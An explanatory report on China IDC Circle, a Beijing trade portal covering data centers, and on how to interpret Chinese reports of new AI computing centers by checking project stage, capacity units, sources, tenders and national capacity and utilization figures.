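# China IDC Circle: a Chinese trade portal on data centers and AI computing power

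## What China IDC Circle is and who runs it

China IDC Circle (中国IDC圈) is a Chinese-language trade portal in Beijing that covers the country's data-center industry. It reports on computing centers that companies and local governments are planning, building or opening, so people who follow China's AI buildout can use it to find projects that may never reach the English-language press. It also has an annual conference and an English site called IDCNOVA. The portal is written for people in the industry, who already know terms that outsiders need explained, such as "internet data center", "intelligent computing center" and "East Data West Computing".

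### The industry it covers

An internet data center, or IDC, is a building that houses computers, connects them to the network and serves paying customers. In China it is also a legal category. The law firm Zhong Lun (2023) takes its definition from the telecom ministry's 2015 catalogue of telecom services, which lists internet data center business as class B11 and defines it as using machine-room facilities to look after customers' servers on an outsourced, rental basis. Running one therefore requires a telecom licence. According to *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（二）*, by the law firm Han Kun, the provincial regulator licenses operators that work within one province, and the national ministry licenses those that work in two or more. Some operators apply at the same time for permission to sell internet access. An operator that builds its own facility also needs land rights and construction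 approvals, so a single project creates records in several government offices.

In *数字地产红海泛舟*, the credit analysts 王 and 崔 (2022) compare the data center business to commercial property, because the operator spends heavily up front and then collects rent and service fees on its racks. They put the Chinese industry's revenue at about 150 billion yuan in 2021, after three years of growth at roughly 31% a year. Despite that growth, the second-tier operators in their sample had heavy debts and kept losing money on their core business. Among the third tier, they worried about short-term debt, internet companies pushing rents down, and new projects that might fill more slowly than planned. They also warned of a possible glut of data centers.

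An intelligent computing center (智算中心) is a data center built mainly for AI chips. Chinese investment research often uses the abbreviation AIDC for much the same thing. *AIDC 研究报告 2025* (任 and 喻, 2025), a report from the economist Ren Zeping's research team, treats the AIDC as an upgraded data center. It stresses that AI chips pack much more computing into each rack and so need different cooling. The report is bullish on the industry and dates the start of a "golden" period to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and set off a rush of domestic investment. It also says that a national survey of computing power was steering resources toward large, efficient operators and hastening the exit of small ones.

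East Data West Computing (东数西算) is the national program that tries to change where data centers are built. Operators prefer the biggest cities and their surroundings. Zhong Lun's lawyers say this is because most end customers are there and the network connections are reliable and relatively cheap. But construction in those places is expensive, energy quotas are tight and approvals are hard to get. Central and western China have land, energy and eager local governments, but they are far from users, which means slower responses and higher charges for moving data between provinces.

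The program addresses that trade-off by naming places where data centers should concentrate and improving the links between them. Work that can tolerate a delay, such as backup storage or offline analysis, can then move west, while work that needs a quick response stays near its users. In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and three other government bodies announced that all eight hubs had been approved. They also marked out ten clusters within the hubs, the specific areas meant for large new data centers. These names appear often in project news.

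| Hub | Cluster or clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei (京津冀) | Zhangjiakou (张家口) |
| Yangtze River Delta (长三角) | The delta's ecological demonstration zone; Wuhu (芜湖) |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area (粤港澳大湾区) | Shaoguan (韶关) |
| Chengdu-Chongqing (成渝) | Tianfu (天府); Chongqing (重庆) |
| Inner Mongolia (内蒙古) | Horinger (和林格尔) |
| Guizhou (贵州) | Gui'an (贵安) |
| Gansu (甘肃) | Qingyang (庆阳) |
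| Ningxia (宁夏) | Zhongwei (中卫) |

The program is still organized around the eight hubs and ten clusters in 2026, according to *关于“数据中心”的报告* by the market research firm 艾媒咨询. The report also describes newer policies favoring Chinese-made chips, low-carbon power and closer ties between computing and networks. It counts server makers, data-center operators, cooling suppliers, network companies and sellers of computing services among the competitors, so "the data-center industry" in Chinese trade news covers much more than the firms that own the buildings. The three most valuable listed companies in its ranking are the server maker Inspur (about 119 billion yuan), the cable maker Zhongtian Technology (about 110 billion) and the data-center operator Range Intelligent (about 109 billion).

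### Two things called IDC

The portal is unrelated to International Data Corporation, the American market research firm also known as IDC. The firm sells research subscriptions to technology vendors, buyers and investors. On its Chinese page, *发现机会并做出明智的决策*, it reports having more than 1,300 analysts.

The confusion would be harmless if the two stuck to different subjects, but the American firm publishes on data centers too. A good specimen is IT之家's *IDC：全球AI数据中心2030年将达5800万架* (2026), a technology news item whose headline gives a forecast from "IDC" of 58 million racks by 2030. Someone who knows the letters only from the portal could easily take this for a figure from the Chinese industry. It comes from International Data Corporation's semiannual tracker and covers the whole world, with about 25 million racks in 2026 as the starting point. (The headline also attaches the number to AI data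 centers, while the opening line has it as all configured racks.)

"IDC" usually means the American firm when a colon and a forecast follow it, and the type of building when it appears next to a mention of a company, a rack or an industrial park. Readers can usually recognize the portal only by its full name, 中国IDC圈.

The same item shows how Chinese news sites republish stories. It appeared on Sina, a large general portal, under another account's name, with a note at the top crediting IT之家 after the word 来源 ("source"). A story that credits China IDC Circle in this way either began there or passed through it, so copies on other sites are not independent confirmation. Readers can then check the company or government notice behind the story.

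### The portal and its English site

The portal's history is much harder to trace than its industry's. The available sources are press coverage of its conference, the organizers' publicity and the listing pages of the English site. None of them establishes when the portal began, which company operates it or who owns that company.

Public records offer a fairly direct way to find out who runs China IDC Circle. Websites hosted in mainland China must display a filing number, normally at the foot of the home page, and the telecom ministry's public register lists the company or person behind each number. The government's company register lists a company's legal representative and usually its shareholders. WeChat, the messaging app on which many Chinese trade outlets publish, shows the registered entity behind an official account. If the website and the WeChat account lead to the same company,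 that is good evidence that the company runs the outlet.

Its sources of income also have to be inferred. Trade publishers commonly earn money from a mix of advertising, event fees, sponsorship, awards and paid research. Events are the visible part of China IDC Circle's business, but their share of its income is unknown. It seems safe to assume that much of the money in this kind of publishing comes from the companies it covers, which are landlords with space to fill and loans to repay, and their suppliers. Announcing a new computing center helps them find tenants and reassure lenders, while nobody has the same reason to announce that a project has stalled. This is a reason to expect more news of projects starting than of projects failing, though not a reason to think that the portal prints falsehoods.

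China IDC Circle probably also publishes little on AI safety, in the sense of preventing AI systems from causing harm. Regulation is a more likely topic, because operating licences, energy quotas and site approvals decide whether a data center project goes ahead. A trade outlet could cover those rules closely without discussing what the AI models running in the data centers may do. This is a guess based on the nature of the business, as no articles were counted.

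IDCNOVA is of limited use to readers who don't know Chinese and want to follow data centers in China, because its listing pages from 2025 and January 2026 carry mainly news from outside the country. It may serve as a digest of data center news worldwide, but a reader who wants to know what is being built in Gansu, for example, will learn more by using a machine translator on the Chinese portal.

### The annual conference

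The China IDC Industry Annual Convention (中国IDC产业年度大典), or IDCC, is the best-documented part of the operation. According to BTW Media's *IDCC 2023 a new vision for the intelligent computing industry*, the 18th edition ran from December 12 to 14, 2023, at the Beijing National Convention Center. The China Communications Industry Association's data center committee (CIDC) hosted it.

That links the committee to the conference, but it doesn't show that the committee owns the portal or that the two share staff or money. Programs for Chinese industry events usually list the host (主办) separately from the organizer that does the practical work (承办), and also list guiding and supporting bodies. An association may contribute its reputation while a media company sells the booths and books the speakers. The credits in a given year's program would show how the work was divided that year. Ownership of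 the portal would have to be checked in the company register.

BTW Media's article also needs some care as a source. It calls the event the top one in "the arithmetic industry", a mistranslation of 算力 ("computing power"), so the text most likely derives from Chinese publicity. The dates and venue are probably reliable, but the praise is very weak evidence of the event's standing.

The organizers say the conference has been held yearly since 2007, which would make the 2025 edition the 19th, but they call it the 20th. They also call the 2023 edition the 18th, which would put the first in 2006 if the event was yearly. They may be counting an earlier meeting that they don't describe as part of the series, or one year may have had two editions, so the founding year is uncertain.

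The attendance figures are harder to reconcile. BTW Media reports nearly 1,000 guests on site in 2023 and nearly 100,000 viewers online. For 2024 the organizers forecast about 20,000 participants. A twentyfold rise in one year is hard to believe, and counting each guest once per day of a three-day event would only triple the total. The 2023 on-site figure probably covers only invited guests in the hall, while the 2024 figure probably includes everyone who registers, visits an exhibition or perhaps watches a stream. The 2023 figure was also reported after the event, while the 2024 figure is a forecast by organizers with tickets and exhibition space to sell. The two figures aren't comparable, and neither is useful for measuring how fast the industry is growing.

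In 2023 the conference also released a research report, two white papers and two documents that BTW Media calls industry standards, though that term may overstate their status. Under Chinese law, a government department issues an "industry standard" (行业标准), whereas an association can issue only a "group standard" (团体标准), which companies adopt voluntarily. If the two documents came from the association, they are more likely to be group standards. They can still show an outsider how the industry defines its terms, but they don't prove that any particular building meets the standards.

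The 2025 edition took place in Beijing on December 10 and 11, together with DITExpo, a trade show for digital infrastructure. If the organizers keep to the pattern, a 2026 edition would be the 21st and fall in December.

An interview from the 2025 event suggests that speakers there may have a commercial interest in what they predict. In *浩云长盛彭轶峰* (林, 2025), Lin Di, a reporter for the news site Huanqiu, interviewed Peng Yifeng, a technology executive at the data-center operator Haoyun Changsheng. Peng argued that hardware and workloads that used to turn over every five or six years now do so in two or three, so any computing center that cannot adapt will be eliminated. Much of what Peng said was a sales pitch, since Haoyun Changsheng sells adaptability through a "toolbox" of interchangeable modules that it combines differently for each site.

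Peng estimated that liquid cooling, which uses liquid instead of air to carry heat away from chips, had only about 15% of the market, although many in the industry regard it as the answer for the hottest AI chips. Very few projects exceeded 100 kilowatts per rack, and most of the market remained between 10 and 20 kilowatts. Peng attributed the slow uptake to China's own chip industry and AI ecosystem being immature, and expected ordinary and AI computing to coexist for a long time. Haoyun Changsheng had installed liquid cooling early, at its second intelligent computing center in Guangzhou, but Peng said the company was still exploring the technology and gathering data there.

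The executive's remarks are more believable than the sales pitch around them, because a company that has already spent money on a technology has little to gain from playing it down. They aren't disinterested, though, since flexible buildings sell best when the transition is slow and uncertain. The 15% figure is also given without a base, so it could be a share of new projects, racks or spending on cooling. Still, as a practitioner's impression, it usefully suggests that not every Chinese site with "intelligent computing" in its name is full of densely packed, liquid-cooled AI chips.

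## How to read a report of a new computing center

Chinese reports of new computing centers tend to lead with one very large number, and much of what it describes may not exist yet. To find out what does exist, a reader can check what stage the project has reached, then what unit the number is in, and then who supplied it. This works equally well for China IDC Circle's stories, company notices, local newspapers and stock exchange filings.

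### Find the stage

A project passes through roughly eight stages. The order can vary, and a large site can be at several stages at once.

| Stage | Chinese | What it commits anyone to | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 签约 | A company and a local government agree on a plan, often loosely | Nearly everything |
| Project filing | 备案 | The company registers what it intends to build | It may go no further |
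| Energy approval | 节能审查, 能评 | Officials accept the site's expected energy use | Grid connection, finance |
| Tender, then award | 招标, 中标 | The buyer invites bids, then chooses a contractor | The contract may cover one building or one substation |
| Ground-breaking | 开工 | Contractors start work and costs mount | Later phases, the schedule |
| Structural completion | 封顶 | The shell of a building is up | Power and cooling equipment |
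| Delivery | 交付 | The operator or builder hands over finished space | Customers may be slow to fill it |
| Equipment installed | 上架 | Somebody has bought the computers | They may run badly or stand idle |

Figures for signed projects are the least reliable. By mid-October 2026, the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia had signed 109 projects with more than 7 million racks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布：绿色算力成为核心竞争力* (2026). The whole country had 15.56 million standard racks in use that June, according to 央视新闻's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). One city is unlikely to add nearly half that number soon.

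A filing is only slightly firmer evidence that a center will be built. In *AI缺电有了新解法！这家产业园刚获批竟吸引百亿元投资*, 张 (2026) reports on a visit to an industrial park in Hainan prefecture, Qinghai, that had 17 projects on file but seven data centers in use or under construction. 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026) reports that more than 50 projects nationwide completed their filing in the first seven months of 2026, but only a small share of them had finished tendering.

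Approval of a site's energy use doesn't guarantee a grid connection. A one-gigawatt campus can need eight connections at 220 or 330 kilovolts, and local grid companies have little spare capacity, according to 钛媒体's *AIDC进入GW时代，数据中心正在换一种活法*.

The word 启动 ("launch") doesn't show how far along a project is, because reports use it for different stages. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) announced an official launch when a planning committee had just approved the design of the first phase. The data-center operator Sinnet (光环新网) used the same word for a center in Horinger, the data-center cluster outside Hohhot. Sinnet's feasibility report of September 2026 dates the project's launch to October 2024 but says that slow approvals and a changing market delayed the start of construction.

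"Topped out" needs a check too, since it may apply to only one of many buildings. Inner Mongolia Daily's *算力项目建设加速推进* (2026) is a photo caption about a project in Horinger planned for 20,000 cabinets, where builders had topped out data center No. 1.

Delivering new cabinets can temporarily lower an operator's profit. 华泰证券's *Awaiting Earnings Release From New AIDC Projects* (2026) reports that Sinnet's net profit fell by 47% in the first half of 2026, partly because it had delivered many new cabinets and was bearing depreciation and electricity costs before customers filled them. Installed equipment can also produce less computing power than planned. 钛媒体's *AIDC步入GW时代，未来数据中心怎么建* describes an unnamed center that opened in late 2024 and was producing only about 60% of its designed computing power three months later. Badly laid cooling pipes were slowing chips down, and single network faults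 were taking whole cabinets offline.

China Mobile's planned computing center in northern Beijing is an example of how long a project can take. The company has a planning permit and expects to break ground in early 2027, finish the civil works that year and have the first computing power running in 2028, according to 北京日报's *京北算力版图再扩容 约10万平方米算力中心明年开建* (2026).

### Identify the unit

Reports commonly give a center's size in P, standard racks, IT load or yuan. IT load, the power available to the computers, is the safest to work from because it doesn't change when a tenant picks different chips. Multiplying it by the PUE gives the power the whole site can draw.

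A figure in P is meaningless without a stated precision. AI chips work faster on shorter numbers, and going from 16 bits (FP16) to 8 bits (FP8) typically doubles a chip's rating, so the same hardware can be rated at 500 P or 1,000 P. China's national total for AI computing uses FP16, but local reports often don't give the precision.

In national statistics, a standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts of capacity, so 100 megawatts equals 40,000 standard racks. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's 2024 report on green computing, 8.1 million standard racks used 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 2.1 kilowatts each, which is compatible with that definition. But the definition isn't universal. A list of approved projects from 上海市经济信息化委 (2023), the Shanghai government's economy and IT commission, gives 18 megawatts for 3,000 "standard racks", or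 6 kilowatts each.

Physical cabinets are also a different unit from standard racks. Sinnet's Horinger project has room for 7,000 to 10,000 cabinets of 12 to 16 kilowatts, with an IT load of 90 to 120 megawatts. That load equals 36,000 to 48,000 standard racks. A count given only in "racks" (机架) or "cabinets" (机柜) can therefore be off by a factor of four or five.

Converting power into P requires a guess about the chips. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and is rated at just under 8 P at FP16, or about 1.3 kilowatts per P. Chinese chips generally need more, and 2 kilowatts per P is a reasonable working figure. For Qingyang, the cluster in Gansu, the conversion can give an unlikely result. 央视新闻 reports just over 110,000 standard racks and 306,000 P there. At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, that is 275 megawatts, or 0.9 kilowatts per P, which would make the cluster more efficient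 than an H100 server. More likely, the racks are larger than 2.5 kilowatts or part of the total is rated at a lower precision than FP16. With 6-kilowatt racks like Shanghai's, the cluster would use 2.2 kilowatts per P, which is believable.

Yuan convert worst of all, because the sum may or may not include the computers. Three projects that quote both money and P come out far apart:

| Project | Investment | Computing power | Yuan per P |
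|---|---|---|---|
| Xingtu, Hainan prefecture (张) | 700 million yuan | 4,590 P | about 153,000 |
| Longjing, Jilin (钛媒体) | 518 million yuan | 2,000 P | 259,000 |
| "Computing power+" cluster, Hainan prefecture (钛媒体) | about 16.2 billion yuan | 40,000 P | about 405,000 |

Differences in precision, chips and the amount of building work could all contribute to the spread. Reports can also get the currency wrong. 钛媒体's article on gigawatt-scale construction first gives the cost of a one-gigawatt center as 4 to 8 billion dollars and later as 4 to 8 billion yuan, about a seventh as much.

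### Find who is speaking

Chinese news reports usually identify the source in a stock phrase near the top. 据……消息 means "according to", and the name in the middle is often the company's own. 从……了解到 means the reporter "learned from" someone, often a local government office. 据介绍 ("according to the introduction") and 据悉 ("reportedly") are vaguer, and the source is usually whoever hosted the event.

An operator is the best source for megawatts and PUE because it knows the design of its building better than anyone. It's a poor source for demand because it wants to attract tenants and investors. Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) reports that shares in Jinko Power, a solar company, rose about 40% in a week around its announcement of a computing center in Zhongwei. Local governments like to give total investment and land area, which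 reflect well on them but reveal little about computing. Equipment sellers also have reasons to praise a project. In Xinjiang Daily's *算力起势* (2026), the testimonial for Xinjiang's way of running computing centers on cheap green power comes from a representative of Huawei, which sells AI chips and servers.

Reports are more reliable when reporters gather their own evidence, as 钛媒体 did with its count from public tender platforms. A listed company's exchange filing is often more reliable still, because the company can face penalties for misleading investors. That may be why Sinnet is so frank about its delays in its filing.

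### A large project: Changji

On October 17, 2026, the operator Centrin Data (中金数据) launched the first phase of a pilot project in Changji, Xinjiang. 睿思网's *中金数据昌吉零碳算力集群先导项目一期工程正式启动 总投资313亿* (2026) relays the company's announcement under a headline that gives the total investment as 31.3 billion yuan, but the launch covered much less than that.

Seetao's *Xinjiang Changji signs a large zero carbon computing power order* (2026) had already covered the project's signing on January 16, when the plan was a pilot followed by expansion elsewhere in Changji. By October, Centrin had split the pilot itself into phases and was launching only the first.

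| | Whole cluster | Pilot | First phase of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 1.44 GW | 360 MW | about 180 MW |
| Investment | 31.368 billion yuan | 7.842 billion yuan | 4.516 billion yuan |
| Share of total IT load | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Yuan per watt of IT load | 21.8 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Standard racks at 2.5 kW | 576,000 | 144,000 | 72,000 |
| Maximum site power at a PUE of 1.2 | 1,728 MW | 432 MW | 216 MW |

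Centrin has started only 12.5% of the headline capacity, and "started" is a generous reading of its word, 启动. The next milestone is structural completion, which the company expects before the second quarter of 2027. The announcement gives no opening date and names no customer.

The whole cluster is also exactly four times the pilot in both megawatts and yuan. The 31.4 billion yuan therefore seems to be the pilot's estimated cost multiplied by four, not a budget for particular buildings. The first phase has half of the pilot's capacity but 58% of its cost, perhaps because it includes things that the whole pilot will share, such as the two 220-kilovolt substations.

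A cost of 25 yuan per watt almost certainly doesn't include AI chips. Sinnet's Horinger project costs 21 to 28 yuan per watt, and its description lists buildings, a substation, and electrical and mechanical works, but no servers. Jinko Power's plan for one gigawatt in Zhongwei comes to 24.5 yuan per watt.

The price of computing power leads to the same answer. At 2 kilowatts per P, 180 megawatts could run about 90,000 P, which would cost 13.7 billion yuan at Xingtu's price, the lowest of the three above. Even if that price includes a building, subtracting Centrin's 4.5 billion first-phase budget to cover it leaves about 9 billion for computers, twice that budget. At the highest of the three prices, equipping the first phase alone would cost more than the headline figure for the entire cluster. So Centrin is most likely constructing a powered, cooled building, and its customers will have to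 supply the chips.

A report may name customers that have not committed to a project. In the same industrial park, China Unicom began a 16,000 P project in May 2026. Xinjiang Daily quotes its manager as saying that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had reached an "intention to cooperate" (合作意向), which is weaker than a contract.

### A small project: Lianghekou

Reports on smaller centers often give a chip count, which allows a quicker check. The Lianghekou tunnel center reportedly has 2,000 chips and 600 P, or 0.3 P per chip. The reader can then compare that figure with the manufacturer's rating for the chip named.

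Nvidia rates its A100 at 0.312 P at FP16, so 2,000 of them would make 624 P, which fits the reported 600 P. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is rated at 0.148 P at FP16 and 0.296 P at FP8. With H20s, the center could still claim about 600 P, but only at FP8, and by the national measure it would have about half the computing power it would have with A100s. With H100s, at about 0.99 P each, 600 P would be far too low, and either the chip count or the total would probably be wrong.

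The chip count also gives a rough idea of size. 钛媒体 quotes an industry rule of thumb that an AI data center draws twice as much power as its chips. The A100 and the H20 each draw up to 400 watts, so a site with 2,000 of either would draw about 1.6 megawatts, less than 1% of the figure for the first phase at Changji.

The same division gives inconsistent results for a much larger center, China Mobile's in Hohhot. In June 2026, Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* reported about 20,000 AI chips and 6.7 EFLOPS, which is 6,700 P, or 0.34 P per chip. In December, People's Daily's *呼和浩特深耕绿色算力新赛道* also reported about 20,000 chips, but more than 20,000 P, or 1 P per chip. A China Mobile manager told People's Daily that 8 billion people doing one calculation a second would need 80 years to match one second of the center's work. That comes to about 20,000 P, so the higher figure isn't a misprint.

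China Mobile finished an expansion there in October, so the center may really have grown, in which case the chip count is probably out of date. Both articles also give the share of Chinese-made chips as just over 89%, which suggests that the second reused an old description and updated only the computing power. A change of precision could explain part of the jump, but going from FP16 to FP8 would normally double the figure, not triple it. Until someone publishes a chip model and a precision, the June figure is safer for comparing the center with others.

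### What a ground-breaking report leaves out: Horinger

In late October 2026 four computing projects broke ground in Horinger. *和林格尔新区四个智算项目集中开工 总投资152亿元* (高, 2026) reports the news from the area's management committee, with the kind of figures local governments like: 15.2 billion yuan of investment, 706 mu of land (about 47 hectares) and more than 630,000 square meters of floor space. The companies are Yungang Intelligent (云港智能), GDS, Centrin Data and Sinnet, and the article describes their green credentials. It doesn't give megawatts, computing capacity in P, chip numbers, phases or completion dates, or divide the investment among the four projects.

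Sinnet's filing gives some of this information for one of the four: 2.5 billion yuan, about 121,000 square meters and 90 to 120 megawatts. If the other three resemble it, the 15.2 billion yuan would buy roughly 550 to 730 megawatts of IT load, while an estimate from floor space gives about 470 to 620. A fair guess for all four when complete is half a gigawatt or a little more, but this rests on a single company, and the total may include phases that nobody has begun.

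The filing also shows how much a plan can change before construction starts. Sinnet's 2024 plan budgeted 1.24 billion yuan for 60 to 100 megawatts. The budget has since doubled, while the low end of the capacity range has risen by half and the high end by only a fifth. Power distribution, air conditioning and the outside power connection account for nearly 93% of the extra cost.

On September 24, 2026, Sinnet had the land but was still seeking its energy quota and construction planning permit. About a month later, the management committee counted the project among the four that had broken ground (开工). Sinnet may have obtained both approvals by then, or 开工 may have meant only a ceremony or preparatory work. A later company filing or the planning authority's permit notices could show which happened.

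## How to check reported capacity against what is built and used

Four national figures from mid-2026 help show the relative size of an announced project: 15.56 million standard racks in use, more than 500 intelligent computing centers in operation, nearly 400 more planned or under construction, and 2.45 million P of AI computing power. The figures come from different agencies and dates, and none measures how much work the computers do.

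### National totals

Two government bodies publish totals for AI computing. The National Data Administration gave the figure of 2.45 million P at an expo on August 29, 2026. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports that this is an FP16 total for the end of July. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gives its own total at government press conferences, and the official transcripts are the best place to check it. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports the total given on July 20, which was 2,185 EFLOPS (2.185 million P) at the end of June, up 177% in a year.

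Earlier totals appear in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

| End of | AI computing | Racks in use | Source of the AI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788,000 P | 10.85 million | Ministry |
| December 2025 | 1,590,000 P | 13.73 million | Data administration |
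| March 2026 | 1,882,000 P | | Ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,185,000 P | 15.56 million | Ministry |
| July 2026 | 2,450,000 P | | Data administration |

Joining the two agencies' figures into one curve is risky. The ministry's total grew by about 100,000 P a month in the second quarter of 2026, but the administration's July figure is 265,000 P higher than the ministry's June figure. Construction may have sped up, or the agencies may now count differently. Their figures nearly matched in the summer of 2025, when the head of the data administration gave a figure of 780,000 P, according to China Daily (2025).

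The counts of centers are the least reliable of the four figures. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary on the website Huxiu, attributes them to the data administration. But the same sentence dates the 2.45 million P to June, a month early, and rounds a sum of roughly 900 centers up to 1,000. Anyone quoting the counts should find the original release first.

### What 15.56 million racks amount to

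At 2.5 kilowatts each, 15.56 million standard racks have a rated capacity of about 39 gigawatts, but the average standard rack used only about 2.1 kilowatts in 2023, presumably including cooling. If that average still holds, the country's data centers draw about 33 gigawatts. About 23 of those reach the computers at the average PUE of 1.42 that 环球网 reports for mid-2025.

AI chips probably account for only a small part of the rated capacity. At the working figure of 2 kilowatts per P, the ministry's 2.185 million P would need about 4.4 gigawatts, or roughly a tenth of it. Most racks must be serving ordinary computing or standing empty. The total is still useful for judging the size of a project. It grew by 4.71 million racks, or nearly 12 gigawatts, in the year to June 2026, so a 100-megawatt center is less than 1% of a year's growth.

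The official total is hard to reconcile with outside estimates. *数据中心系列研究（2）* (2026), a report from the brokerage BOCOM International (交银国际), cites a forecast by the property consultancy JLL that data-center capacity in the Asia-Pacific region will grow from 32 gigawatts to 57 by 2030. But the official total for China alone was 13.73 million racks, or 34 gigawatts, at the end of 2025. A table in the same report puts the region's operating capacity at only 12.2 gigawatts, counting rented space and the largest cloud companies' sites.

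China can't have more capacity than the region it belongs to, so the definitions must differ. JLL's estimate seems to include companies' own server rooms, since its forecast shows them shrinking, so their omission can't explain the gap. The Chinese statistics may cover many small telecom and government rooms that a property consultancy never sees, or the 2.5-kilowatt rating may exceed the power that many sites can supply. Either way, the rack total is more useful for tracking China's capacity over time than for comparing it with other countries'.

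Chip supply provides a check that doesn't depend on rack counts. The ministry's AI total rose by about 1.4 million P in the year to June 2026. Huawei rates its CloudMatrix 384 system, which has 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, at about 300 P, or 0.78 P per chip. The year's growth equals about 1.8 million of those chips. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026. The reported growth is possible, but it would require a large part of a year's domestic output or a lot of imported chips.

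### What East Data West Computing has produced

The program has concentrated AI computing in its hubs. 高 and 向 report that the eight hubs and three newer areas for coordinating computing with power supply hold over 85% of the national total. AGI-Signal's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* (2026) gives 87.3% for the eight hubs alone at the end of 2025 and credits the figure to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The article is labeled as AI-generated, so its figure still needs checking against the CAICT source, but "over 80%" looks safe.

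The hubs' share doesn't show that AI computing has moved west, because three of the hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) gives the ministry's regional split for June 2026 as 55.9% in the east, 32.6% in the west, 10.6% in central China and 0.9% in the northeast. A center in Zhangjiakou, which serves Beijing from neighboring Hebei, counts toward both the hubs' share and the eastern share.

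央视新闻 reports 306,000 P in Qingyang, in western China, one of the largest reported totals. That would be about an eighth of the country's AI computing, though some of it may not be rated at FP16.

Hohhot's target is far above its existing capacity. 廉 (2026), in the national statistics bureau's newspaper, reports that the city had passed 125,000 P by June, 96% of it for AI, and was aiming for more than 400,000 P by the end of the year. To meet that target, it would have to add about 39,000 P a month, nearly two-fifths of the ministry's recent growth figure for all of China. The city planned 90 projects in 2026 with a total investment of 200 billion yuan, but projects on a year's list may not open that year.

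Most of Ulanqab's reported capacity is still planned. 赛格大道 gives 12.5 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity in June 2026, compared with about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. The difference, 11.3 gigawatts, is almost as much as the whole country added in the year to June. VNET, which 交银国际 describes as China's second-largest independent data-center operator, planned to deliver 450 to 500 megawatts in all of 2026. At that rate, VNET alone would need more than 20 years to build the rest of Ulanqab's capacity. Other operators are building there too, but the 12.5-gigawatt total is a very poor guide to how much will be running in 2027.

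Satellite images can help check a single large site. The research group Epoch AI uses them to estimate the power of large AI data centers from the cooling equipment outside. Images can also show whether a building in Ulanqab or Horinger exists and has cooling, but not whether there are chips inside.

### Checking projects through tenders

A tender is a good sign that a project has moved beyond announcements, because somebody has to specify the work and agree to pay for it. 钛媒体 published a count of at least 158 data-center contracts above 100 million yuan for January to July 2026. They were worth over 113 billion yuan in total, and both the number and the value were up by more than 18% on a year earlier. The compilers searched the government procurement site (中国政府采购网), a public tendering platform and three commercial databases: Tianyancha (天眼查), Qichacha (企查查) and Xunbiaobao (寻标宝). They call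 the count incomplete.

The contracts support the official account of where building is happening. Zhongwei had 18 contracts, Hohhot 11, Shaoguan 10, and Wuhu, Qingyang and Shanghai 7 each. All six cities contain or adjoin one of the program's ten clusters (the Yangtze delta's demonstration zone includes part of Shanghai), and together they had 38% of the contracts.

The total in yuan is a weaker guide to AI construction. Roughly a quarter of it is server purchases by China Mobile (about 17.7 billion yuan) and China Telecom (about 11.5 billion), and both orders were for servers built around ordinary processors, not AI chips. A single project in Hainan prefecture adds another 16.2 billion. With a few orders this large, the total's 18% growth could easily have been 5% or 30% if one buyer had signed a month earlier or later.

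The number of contracts can also differ from the number of centers, because one site may need separate contracts for construction, a substation, cooling and servers, and some of these may fall below 100 million yuan. Private companies generally don't have to buy through public tenders, so Alibaba or ByteDance could fill a building without any of the purchases appearing on these platforms. This may be why Ulanqab, where private companies are prominent, isn't among the leading cities in the count.

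Tenders are most useful for checking state-backed projects. A reader can search for the project's name and then its owner, since the tender may use a different title. If a local government company announced a center a year ago and has still not invited bids for the building or the power supply, the project is probably stuck. A missing tender is not evidence that a private project is stuck.

Telecom operators have also begun to buy AI output instead of equipment. In April 2026 China Telecom's Ningxia branch invited bids for up to 17.4 billion yuan of capacity to generate tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The suppliers must provide the chips and software. A contract like this shows demand for computing, but the suppliers may use chips that were already running elsewhere.

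### How much capacity is idle

Official documents and news reports use "utilization" for at least two things. A glossary on the Beijing city government's website defines a data center's utilization rate (利用率), also called rack occupancy (上架率), as the share of its racks in use. China does fairly well by that measure. 周 and 唐 report a national rate of 71.4% in June 2026. Applied to the rack total, that rate would leave about 4.5 million standard racks empty, or 11 gigawatts of rated capacity. But a rack in use can hold idle chips, and the rate covers ordinary data centers as well as AI ones.

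赛格大道 quotes two much lower figures for AI chips. The first, credited to CAICT, is that AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. The second, credited to a research institute of the server maker Inspur, is that intelligent computing centers use about 30% of their computing power on average.

The first figure, 3.8 billion card-hours, is too small to cover the whole country. A year has 8,760 hours, so the figure equals about 434,000 chips available all year. The ministry's total for June 2025, the middle of that year, would require about 800,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, or about 2.5 million as fast as the older A100. The card-hour figure therefore covers between about a sixth and just over half of China's AI computing, probably closer to a sixth because few chips in China are as fast as an H100.

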